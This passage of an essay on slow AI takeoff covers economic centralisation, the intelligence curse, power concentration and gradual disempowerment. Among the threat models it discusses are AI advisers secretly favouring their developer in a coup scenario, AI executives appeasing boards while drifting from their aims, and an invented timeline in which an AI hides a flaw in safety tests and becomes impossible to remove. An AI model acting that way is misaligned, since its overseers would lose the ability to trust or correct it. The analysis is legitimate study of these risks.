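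Dai then conceded that he had oversimplified. He expected more ordinary forces to favour centralisation long before anyone competes for the universe. Authoritarian governments already tend to gather power, and some other countries lack laws that would stop companies from centralising the economy. Leaders and voters both want military power, diplomatic influence and prestige. The only opposing force he saw was political resistance in some countries, and if those countries fell far behind, they would have little influence on the future. Shah accepted that direct military competition would create the pressure Dai described.

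The pressure to centralise depends on whether centralisation raises output once or makes the economy grow faster. Suppose two countries start out equal and one of them centralises. If this makes its economy a third more productive but doesn't change its growth rate, the other country will always produce three-quarters as much, a disadvantage it can survive. If its economy instead grows a third faster, the centralised economy will double four times while the other doubles three times, and end up twice as large. At today's growth rate that would take about 75 years, but if the slower economy doubled every year, it would take three. Shah's objection is therefore quite good for the early years of a slow takeoff and gets weaker as growth speeds up.

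Shulman had made a similar argument about emulations, which Dai quotes in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned self-sacrificing emulations might have to lift the ban or let a less scrupulous country become strong enough to disarm it.

History offers some support for the idea that competition can reshape states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites examples from *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were very effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. Neither change required rulers to understand how competition reshapes states.

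Dai's example was the Soviet Union. Many Western intellectuals had favoured central planning on theoretical grounds even before the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform those of the West. When it did look that way, many Westerners wanted to switch to central planning. Dai inferred that if one country put a single AGI in charge of everything, others would find it hard to resist doing the same. But he added that the example was also a warning against using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

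The warning seems at least as strong as the argument. Western countries felt pressure to centralise and mostly didn't, while the Soviet Union lasted for nearly 70 years with a system that worked worse. Countries may therefore centralise by mistake, and competition may take decades to correct the mistake.

### The debate about central planning

Economists argued for much of the 20th century about whether a central planner could run an economy well. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises the main positions. Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, the planner can't tell which of two ways of making something wastes less. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them during shortages and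 lowering them during surpluses.

Friedrich Hayek moved the debate from calculation to knowledge when he argued in 1945 that no single mind ever has all the knowledge a planner would need. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains that he thought this knowledge was local and often tacit, meaning people can use it but struggle to put it into words. Circumstances also change quickly, so a planner may react too late even with good information. Prices help because they compress what many people know about scarcity and demand into a number that anyone can act on.

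A small example separates these problems. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Each ton of steel uses up 0.5 tons of coal, and each ton of coal uses up 0.2 tons of steel. A planner who wants 90 tons of steel for other purposes, and no spare coal, has to solve two equations:

steel = 0.2 × coal + 90

coal = 0.5 × steel

The answer is 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal. A real economy would need millions of equations, but most products use only a few others directly, so the calculation is much easier than it sounds. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation shouldn't be an issue. Extra computing power therefore answers an objection that was already weak. AI might even make the calculation harder, since an economy full of AI workers would probably make more kinds of things and change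 its methods more often.

The planner also has to know the figures 0.5 and 0.2. Perhaps the furnace needs less coal on dry days, and only the person who runs it has noticed. Hayek wrote that knowledge of this kind "cannot enter into statistics". The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) asked whether AI has changed this. In the version of his essay that Khaleej Times published, he took Hayek's remark to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle dispersed knowledge.

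Hayek's objection looks too pessimistic about AI, which can learn from examples what nobody has put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens the objection in two ways. It can turn tacit local knowledge into a form people can record and transfer, and it can process far more information in one place. Goldfarb describes their model in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* as an organisation with a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". Headquarters has to leave decisions about the furnace to the local person while only she understands it, but can make them itself once an AI has learned what she knows.

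Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, though they also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation. They find that early evidence largely fits their predictions. A central planner, however, would have to do more than capture existing knowledge. A planner who knew everything a furnace operator knows today still wouldn't know what people will want next year or which invention will work. Nobody knows these things yet, and markets help people find out by letting them risk money on different guesses.

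Incentives are a separate problem. If the furnace manager exaggerates to avoid running short, claiming that each ton of steel takes 0.6 tons of coal, the plan will call for about 61 tons of coal instead of 50. AI could help the planner most here, because an AI manager with the same intent alignment as the planner would have no reason to exaggerate. But ordinary citizens would still have a reason to whenever the government handed out goods based on what they said they needed.

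Dai's proposal doesn't require a single detailed plan, however, because a government could own everything and still let AI managers make decisions on the spot and trade with one another at internal prices, somewhat as Lange suggested. This would avoid much of Hayek's objection while keeping the managers honest. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog similarly argues that an economy could become far more centralised than today's without being completely planned, since neither a human body nor an ant colony is centrally planned.

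Such an economy would still lack the outside check that Patel thought even a well-run firm needs. A country whose economy had one owner could compare itself only with other countries. If copies of one AGI all made the same mistake about which technology to develop, no domestic competitor would prove them wrong. Private ownership may not provide much of a check either if only a few companies remain. Acemoglu thought the deeper challenge to Hayek was that markets might stop decentralising information, because the leading AI companies make their money by centralising it.

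Fernández Salguero's simulation shows how hard it is to compare planning and markets fairly. It runs the same invented economy of 150 sectors under a planner and under a market of 140 firms, then scores each on unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other failings. Lower scores are better, and the planner averages 0.10 to the market's 0.31. But Fernández Salguero explains that several design choices favour the planner. In a representative run, 41% of the sectors had no firm at all. Only the planner could use the table showing which products go into which. The model also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it gave nobody a way to invent a new product. The result is therefore almost no evidence that planning works better.

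### The intelligence curse

Even a very efficient planned economy could be a terrible place to live. Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove much of governments' incentive to look after their citizens. In their view, powerful organisations care about ordinary people mainly because those people provide taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' power through votes or revolt.

Many oil states already get by without much tax revenue from their citizens. Good schools produce better taxpayers, which a government that lives on oil money doesn't need. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. If AI did nearly all the work, every government could live on income from AI in the same way. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

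Drago and Laine expect AI's version of the resource curse to be stronger than the original. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop industries that employ people, but AI doesn't. Oil states also need soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might replace. Unlike many people who worry about concentrated power, Drago and Laine expect a fairly slow takeoff with several rival powers. They think this rivalry wouldn't protect citizens, because a country that taxed AI to give everyone an income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

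The record of resource-rich countries is much more mixed than the analogy suggests. Drago and Laine quote research by Eibl and Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

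Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets look like these. But Norway and Congo have very different outcomes despite almost the same share. Norway has the second-highest score in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, while Congo is among the five poorest countries. The share of revenue alone is therefore not a reliable way to predict how a government will treat people.

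Institutions seem to matter more. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They respond that few countries are governed as well as Norway and that freedom has been declining worldwide for 19 years. That is fair, but on their own evidence, established democracies still have much better odds than the word "curse" implies.

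*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that cheap AI labour removes a major incentive for governments to serve their citizens, but expects existing democracies to last at least a while without it. Habits, laws and elections could keep a government paying for schools long after it stopped needing educated workers. For the same reason, some critics consider the intelligence curse less urgent than a coup or AI propaganda, either of which could destroy a democracy much faster. But these dangers add to one another, because a coup is easier when the army is automated and nobody needs the work of people who might strike.

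Citizens of autocracies have fewer protections. According to Eibl and Hertog, credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against rulers with advanced AI. Rulers could withdraw concessions later, AI surveillance could find nearly every plot, and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising.

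Nationalisation would make part of this problem worse, because a government that owned all the AI wouldn't depend on private companies for taxes. But the Norwegian state owns much of the country's oil industry, and Norwegians have benefited greatly from it. State ownership is dangerous mainly when citizens don't control the state, which is also where Shah saw the danger.

### Extreme concentration of power

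The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers this kind of outcome one of the world's most pressing problems. In its profile of the subject, *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. She describes several ways AI could let a handful of people make all the important decisions.

A small group might seize control of a government, for example if military AI systems obeyed the head of state instead of the law, or if their developer had secretly made them loyal to itself. One country or company might become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrained it, as in Forethought's scenario of a country that outgrows the rest of the world. People might also lose the ability to understand what was happening, perhaps because they relied on AI advisers that favoured the companies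 that built them. Each of these developments would make the others easier.

Big projects have needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade these workers that the work is at least acceptable. Dai's AI workers would save an enormous amount on supervision, but they would also carry out orders that human workers might refuse.

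State control of AI wouldn't necessarily prevent a small group from seizing power. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the American government fears falling behind China and merges all American AI development into one secret project. The leading company gets three of the nine seats on the project's governing council and supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly further the company's interests until its executives are able to seize control openly. Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

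She also gives reasons to think power may stay dispersed. Most powerful people would lose if one small group took over, so they have good reason to prevent it. Anyone who doubts that AI is aligned may also hesitate to rely on it in a coup, since it could turn on them.

Dai's mechanism is not among the profile's main routes, and people disagree about whether it should be. Those who would add it see economies of scale as the most important way for one actor to dominate economically. Others think scale matters only for an actor that also has much better AI than its rivals. If many countries had similar AI and each found that a single system ran its economy best, they could all centralise and none would pull ahead. They might instead find that centralising reduces innovation too much or makes shared failures too likely.

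The opposing view is mostly right about countries of similar size. But a large country could gain more from economies of scale than a small one, even if both used the same AI. Scale could also concentrate power *within* countries, even if all of them had equally good AI. If a hundred governments each put their economy under one AGI that obeyed one leader, the world would still be multipolar in the sense of having a hundred independent powers, but nearly everyone living in them would be powerless.

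### State control of AI companies in 2026

By December 2026, the American government was much more involved in AI than most older accounts of slow takeoff had assumed, but it had not come close to nationalising the industry. In June, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds.

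A 5% stake gives a government some income but very little control, so it resembles Norway's oil fund more than Dai's single owner. The fund would also be rather small. To match Norway's $300,000 per person, the American stakes would have to be worth about $100 trillion, which would make the companies worth about $2,000 trillion, or five times all the physical capital in the world.

In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force started with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The companies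 promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to start meeting by 31 January 2027.

These arrangements leave the companies in private hands. But the government says it aims to stay ahead, and Dai expected this kind of competition for power and prestige to drive centralisation. We also can't infer much from American policy about authoritarian countries, where he expected less resistance to centralisation.

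There are also arguments for nationalising AI companies that don't depend on efficiency. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. A government persuaded by this could take over the industry even if Dai is wrong about economies of scale, and its citizens would then depend just as heavily on being able to control the government.

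## Whether people keep their share of wealth and influence

People who can't rely on their government might still be able to rely on what they own. A family that holds a billionth of the world's wealth both before and after AGI would probably be much richer and no less influential. But this works only if ordinary owners can compete on the same terms as everyone else, and it doesn't help people who own nothing and live on their wages.

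### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano set out the hopeful case in 2019 and called it the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from an old argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

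If people have intent-aligned AI that is as capable as anyone else's, they can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain resources. Suppose people own 90% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI owns 10%. People could split into nine groups, each as rich as the AI, and each could follow the AI's strategy. The ten would then be evenly matched, so on average each should end up with a tenth of the resources, and people should still have 90%. People can do this before they know what they ultimately want, because money, energy and computers are useful for almost any purpose.

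Christiano also listed ways this could fail. People might be unable to make AI intent-aligned, or might manage it only by making the AI less capable. People's values might drift over the long run. An AI, which doesn't need food or air, could make threats that people can't return. Many people care little about the distant future, so they may spend what they have or hand it to an AI that nobody has properly checked.

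Dai also worried that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will respect its owner's mistakes too, while an unaligned rival might follow a plan too subtle for any person to understand or approve. Christiano answered that owners could tell their AI to make money and keep them in control of it, without having to approve the plan itself. The AI would learn which resources matter from the judgements of an even more capable system. This would help owners who want sensible things but can't see how to get them, though not owners who want something foolish.

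Dai's argument about large firms raises another difficulty. The nine groups in the example are as rich as their rival, but a real owner may be much poorer than her rival and so unable to copy a strategy that needs a billion AI workers. She could still buy shares in the company that has those workers, and would keep up as long as small investors earned the same returns as large ones.

Spending is the easiest of these failures to quantify. Suppose two owners each start with half of all capital, which earns 30% a year. One reinvests all of his return, while the other spends a fifth of hers, so her capital grows by only 24% a year. After ten years, his capital has grown 13.8-fold and hers 8.6-fold, and her share has fallen from half to about 38%.

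| Year | Her share if she always spends a fifth of her return | Her share if she never spends more than in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 45% |
| 20 | 28% | 44% |
| 30 | 20% | 44% |

If a person's spending keeps pace with her wealth, her share of wealth eventually falls to nothing. If her spending stays at the first year's level, it soon becomes trivial compared with her capital, and her share never drops below 44%. People could therefore live comfortably through very fast growth without giving up much influence, as long as they didn't keep spending a constant fraction of their growing wealth.

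Christiano made much the same point with a milder example. He estimated that if most people save 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, her share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. It would actually fall by about a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

### Companies that serve nobody

In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people might lose everything to a "production web" of automated companies, with no single AI or person responsible.

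The scenario begins with software that recommends better business decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't do the same become less competitive. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, until they can operate without anyone else. They replace their human workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and antitrust law doesn't help because it targets harm to consumers. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need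 but machines don't.

Critch retells the story with different details but always the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs to compete. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend gets distracted, the others keep going and the distracted friend catches up. Correcting one company's AI might likewise achieve little while competition rewards other companies for carrying on. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align individual AI systems.

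Christiano replied that competition explains why companies would produce a great deal, but that the story leaves out its most important step, which is why nobody would benefit from it. A company with intent-aligned AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits, but it would do this for its shareholders, who could eventually ask for the money. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it had to build factories.

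Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If a board makes its AI chief executive stop and check each decision, the company will lose to faster rivals. So each board lets its AI act longer without checking, while wishing the others would slow down. Small errors then accumulate, as they do between the layers of Williamson's hierarchy. If every decision preserves 99.9% of what the board wanted, only 37% remains after a thousand decisions.

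Christiano considered such an AI plainly misaligned, because it kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted. Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would step in. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that their leaders would hear about the danger in time if their AI advisers were honest. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

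Christiano and Shulman seem right that the production web needs AI systems that mislead or ignore their owners. But Critch gives a good reason why owners might accept such systems, and how much it matters depends on how long it takes to check an AI's decisions. Boards would have little reason to skip the check if an honest AI could explain a month of decisions in an afternoon, but many would skip it if doing it properly took weeks.

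The exchange also touched on Dai's argument about shared values. Critch suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate with one another better than whole societies can, because they have simpler aims. Christiano couldn't see why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the companies that cooperated. The savings Dai describes come from workers who all serve one owner, whereas the companies in a production web have different owners.

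### Machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Ely and Szentes model more precisely how competition could favour AI that makes nothing for people. In their model, machines use electricity to make goods for people and to make new machines. Each machine's software decides how many new machines to make before it makes anything else, and every new machine gets a copy of that software. People decide how much of a fixed supply of electricity each machine receives, so they can always unplug it.

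Suppose a machine that receives e units of electricity makes 4e/(1+e) units of output and then wears out, and that the economy has one unit of electricity. People do best with a single machine, which makes two units of output, one to replace itself and one of goods for people. With three machines, each gets a third of the electricity and makes one unit, which is just enough to replace itself, so people get nothing.

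Suppose a copying error produces a variant that makes 1.1 new machines before it makes any goods. If buyers can read the software, they will pay nothing for these machines, so a firm running the variant would earn only 0.9 from selling goods and pay 1 for electricity. Competition would then protect people by pushing the firm to unplug it.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant gets as much electricity as any other machine and becomes 2.6 times as common in ten generations. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is then for machines to make only machines. This can happen without anyone wanting it or even noticing the variant, because each firm is only buying what look like ordinary machines at the market price.

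Their main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has made. They prove that consumption is still zero, however accurate the reading. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones. A variant that makes 1.05 copies gives an abnormal reading about one time in eight. If buyers scrap its copies whenever that happens, it dies out. A variant that makes 1.01 copies gives an abnormal reading only about one time in 200, so it still grows by about 0.5% per generation. In the model, as deviations get smaller, the chance of detecting them falls much faster than the profit from them.

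This argument is clever but less alarming than it sounds. The proof doesn't establish how quickly a variant spreads. In the example, the variant takes about 140 generations to double its share. If readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing variant would take about 14,000. The proof also depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, one in 20 of the 1.01 variant's readings would be impossible for a normal machine, and buyers who scrapped its copies would eliminate it. Buyers in the model also trust any reading a normal machine could produce, however unlikely.

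The model also has no developer who can correct the software. Today, companies copy an AI from a master version, so an error in one copy doesn't spread to the rest, and they can withdraw a bad version. This is closer to breeding farm animals than to natural selection. However, Ely and Szentes point out that companies already use AI to train AI. If AI systems did most of the design of their successors, a small bias towards systems like themselves could persist for many generations. Their model is therefore a better guide to an economy in which people have stopped supervising AI development than to one in which they still control each new version.

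### Wages and the capital share

Most people own little, so their share of wealth and influence depends heavily on how AI affects wages. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* approaches this question through the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and companies instead of to workers. In developed countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%.

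In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated tools, each tool earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the American economy, that capital is not a close substitute for labour. But they think Piketty will probably be right about the future, because robots that can use tools would remove this limit.

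A standard formula shows the difference. Suppose the number of workers stays the same while the amount of capital, K, grows from a starting value of 1. Output is

(K^ρ/3 + 2/3)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is higher if capital can replace workers more easily. The table compares ρ = −1, when it replaces them poorly, with ρ = 0.5, when it replaces them well.

| Capital | Output (replaces poorly) | Wage | Capital share | Output (replaces well) | Wage | Capital share |
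|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5% | 16 | 4.0 | 83% |

When capital is a good substitute for workers, their share of income falls from 67% to 17%, but their wages still rise fourfold. A capital share near 100% therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer. It does make them less important as customers, and they may be able to afford less of anything in fixed supply. If land rents rose in line with output, a worker in the last row could buy four times as many goods as before but rent only a quarter as much land.

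Even this formula assumes that machines and workers are somewhat different. If a robot can do exactly what a worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than the robot costs. Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy with AGI gives a similar result. In it, computers take over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

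In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh described a model that allows for a happier outcome. They treat work as a set of tasks, which AI automates from the simplest to the most complex. If the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, and enough of them are very complex, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages could fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers would crowd into the remaining tasks before there was enough capital to employ them productively.

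These accounts differ in their assumptions about whether any essential work will remain beyond AI. Restrepo assumes that none will, Trammell and Patel expect that eventually none will, and Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. Current wages can't settle the question because they could rise for years in either case, much as coordinators' pay does at first in one example by Imas and colleagues.

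People may also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human to do them. If everyone spent 5% of their income on live musicians, priests and human carers, workers' share of income couldn't fall below about 5%, however good the robots became. That could be a lot of money in a very rich economy, although it would give workers little power over the other 95%.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, how much each person received would depend on how much capital they owned. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

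The Gini coefficient for income would therefore rise to about 0.75 if everyone's wealth earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise even further. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and a cheap house in Kansas City does not help build robots. Company shares should gain much more, and they are owned far less equally, with a Gini coefficient that appears to be well over 0.9.

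Inequality would at least stop growing if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. An owner needs much the same conditions to keep her share by copying her rivals. Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal, because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. If two owners start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, but one earns 25% a year and the other 30%, the first owner's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% in ten years.

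New entrepreneurs have often displaced old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing investors own. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because imported equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. If machines could do all the work, having many workers would no longer be an advantage, and countries' relative incomes per person would roughly reflect how much capital they started with. Some countries with useful natural resources might still catch up.

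Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or the income from it would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) found it hard to keep track of the separate questions behind this conclusion, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much investment returns differ and who really pays a tax.

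Owners can't live on money they need to replace worn-out machines. If capital were worth twice the economy's annual output and a quarter of it wore out each year, replacing it would take half of all output. Owners could then have much less to spend than a very high capital share would imply. But wear alone wouldn't make ownership more equal.

The word "global" may also be too strong. Christiano noted in his exchange with Critch that taxes typically transfer far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the high savers gain by saving. A large country could therefore slow the concentration of wealth considerably by itself. The main risk is that owners would move their capital to countries with lower taxes, which is easier for software than for power stations and factories.

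### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues brought many of these concerns together in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they have depended on people to function. AI could remove this dependence in all three through a series of individually sensible decisions, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

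People have economic influence as workers, who can refuse to do a job, and as customers, who decide what sells. AI could weaken both. Hadfield and Koh consider a market where people let AI agents do their shopping. If the agents make independent mistakes, these mostly cancel out in a large market. But if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or a third party manipulates them, prices stop reflecting what people want. Companies would then respond more to customers' AI agents than to the customers. Even quite good agents would have this effect if they shared a flaw.

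Culture has also depended on people, who create stories, news and political arguments and choose which ones to pass on. As AI systems do more of the creating and choosing, ideas could spread widely without doing anyone much good. The state would also need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people would have less leverage over it. Drago and Laine call this loss of leverage the intelligence curse.

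Kulveit and colleagues think a loss in one area would make losses in others harder to repair. When people fare badly in an economy, they usually respond by voting for different laws. But automated companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-written news could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to influence their future, or even to meet their basic needs.

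The main objection, which Christiano and Shulman made to Critch, is that honest, intent-aligned AI systems will tell people that they are losing influence and help them stop it. "Gradual Disempowerment" partly answers that people may see the problem and still be unable to act alone. A company that kept its human managers would lose customers, and a country that banned AI officials might fall behind its neighbours. Honest advice helps much more when the people receiving it can make a binding agreement. Two large governments might make one, but thousands of competing companies probably couldn't without a law.

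Critics can also object that people will still own the machines. If a few thousand shareholders control the automated companies and get what they want from them, most people have lost their influence to other people, though humanity as a whole has kept it. This would be little comfort to the majority, but it affects which remedies would work. Taxes and wider share ownership would help if a small group of owners had control. They would help much less if the owners had lost control too, because new shareholders would have no more control than the old ones.

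These two possibilities are hard to tell apart early on, since the capital share would rise in both. A better sign would be whether companies reliably obey unwelcome instructions from their owners, such as to pay out profits instead of reinvesting them, or to replace an AI manager with a slower one. If they do, owners still have control. Owners have started to lose it if boards stop giving such instructions because they no longer understand the business, or because obeying would ruin the company.

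A survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that, by 2026, AI had hardly begun to reduce people's importance as workers. Most people therefore still had economic leverage as well as votes, and could use both to decide who would own the machines. The survey is weak evidence against "Gradual Disempowerment", which predicts that people will lose influence only after AI replaces much of their work.

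## Whether a slow takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes

Votes and economic leverage help people only if they notice a problem while they can still fix it. The strongest reason to prefer a slow takeoff is that it should provide earlier and clearer warnings than a fast one. Whether those warnings lead to action in time depends on what people watch for and whether the companies that see them can afford to stop.

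### Learning from small failures

Companies and politicians may ignore a theoretical argument that AI is dangerous, but they will probably listen once an AI system has cost somebody millions of dollars. If small failures come before large ones, as Drexler expected, failures of that size should come well before any unrecoverable ones and would give legislators something specific to regulate.

Altman once used a version of this argument to defend building AGI soon. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. An early start would make coordination easier and leave less unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump. The weakness of this plan is that a company can bring AGI forward but has much less control over the speed of the takeoff.

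Small steps aren't safe in themselves. Suppose developers reach a very powerful AI in 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is 63%, which is worse than a single leap with a 50% risk. But if each step teaches developers enough to cut the risk of the next one by a tenth, the total risk is only about 10%. In this example, nearly all the benefit of going slowly comes from learning.

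People may not learn from early mistakes, though. Every step that goes well makes the next warning sound more alarmist, and people tend to stop checking a system that has been reliable. Developers may also misdiagnose a failure, deciding that an AI misbehaved because it wasn't clever enough and responding by building a cleverer one. Christiano worries that if developers fix small failures promptly, there might be no medium-sized one to serve as a warning. On the other hand, a serious but local accident could make everyone accept expensive precautions, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

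### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before an AI does anything dramatic. He thinks there is a good chance it will also come before AI speeds up economic growth, which would make world output a poor warning sign.

Both events would result from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the whole economy also requires designing new products, building factories and displacing established companies. An AI with bad aims might only need to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work, and many of them would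 already like to believe that.

The invented timeline below shows how this could happen in a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test.

| Year | World growth | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | A developer trains an AI that could do most office work, but only governments and a few huge companies can afford to run it |
| 2 | 3% | The AI helps a government test newer systems for safety, and conceals a flaw in the tests |
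| 3 | 3% | The newer systems run military logistics and check one another, and nobody can remove them any more |
| 4 | 3% | Running costs fall, and companies start building robot factories |
| 5 | 6% | The first factories open |
| 6 | 12% | Robots spread through manufacturing |
| 7–9 | 20%, 30%, 50% | Robots and AI workers spread through the rest of the economy |
| 10 | 100% | World output doubles in a single year |

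Output grows 2.6-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. But the point of no return comes in year 3, while growth is still normal. A government that planned to act once growth reached 10% would act in year 6, three years too late.

The result depends entirely on how long the two delays are. If factories took one year to build and the AI needed ten years to make itself irremovable, output would give plenty of warning. So the timeline shows only that Christiano's test can't guarantee time to react.

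Kokotajlo also used a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was probably too late for anyone else to reverse this, even though the industrial revolution didn't begin until around 1760 and world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850.

One reply was that growth had already sped up in the conquering countries. The British population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries was a better measure, and that the example supported him less than he had thought. He may have conceded too much, because in the same figures the Spanish population grew by only 0.13% a year, more slowly than the world's, although Spain built one of the largest of these empires. Population is a rough proxy for output, but anyone looking for rapid growth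 in the conquering countries could have missed Spain.

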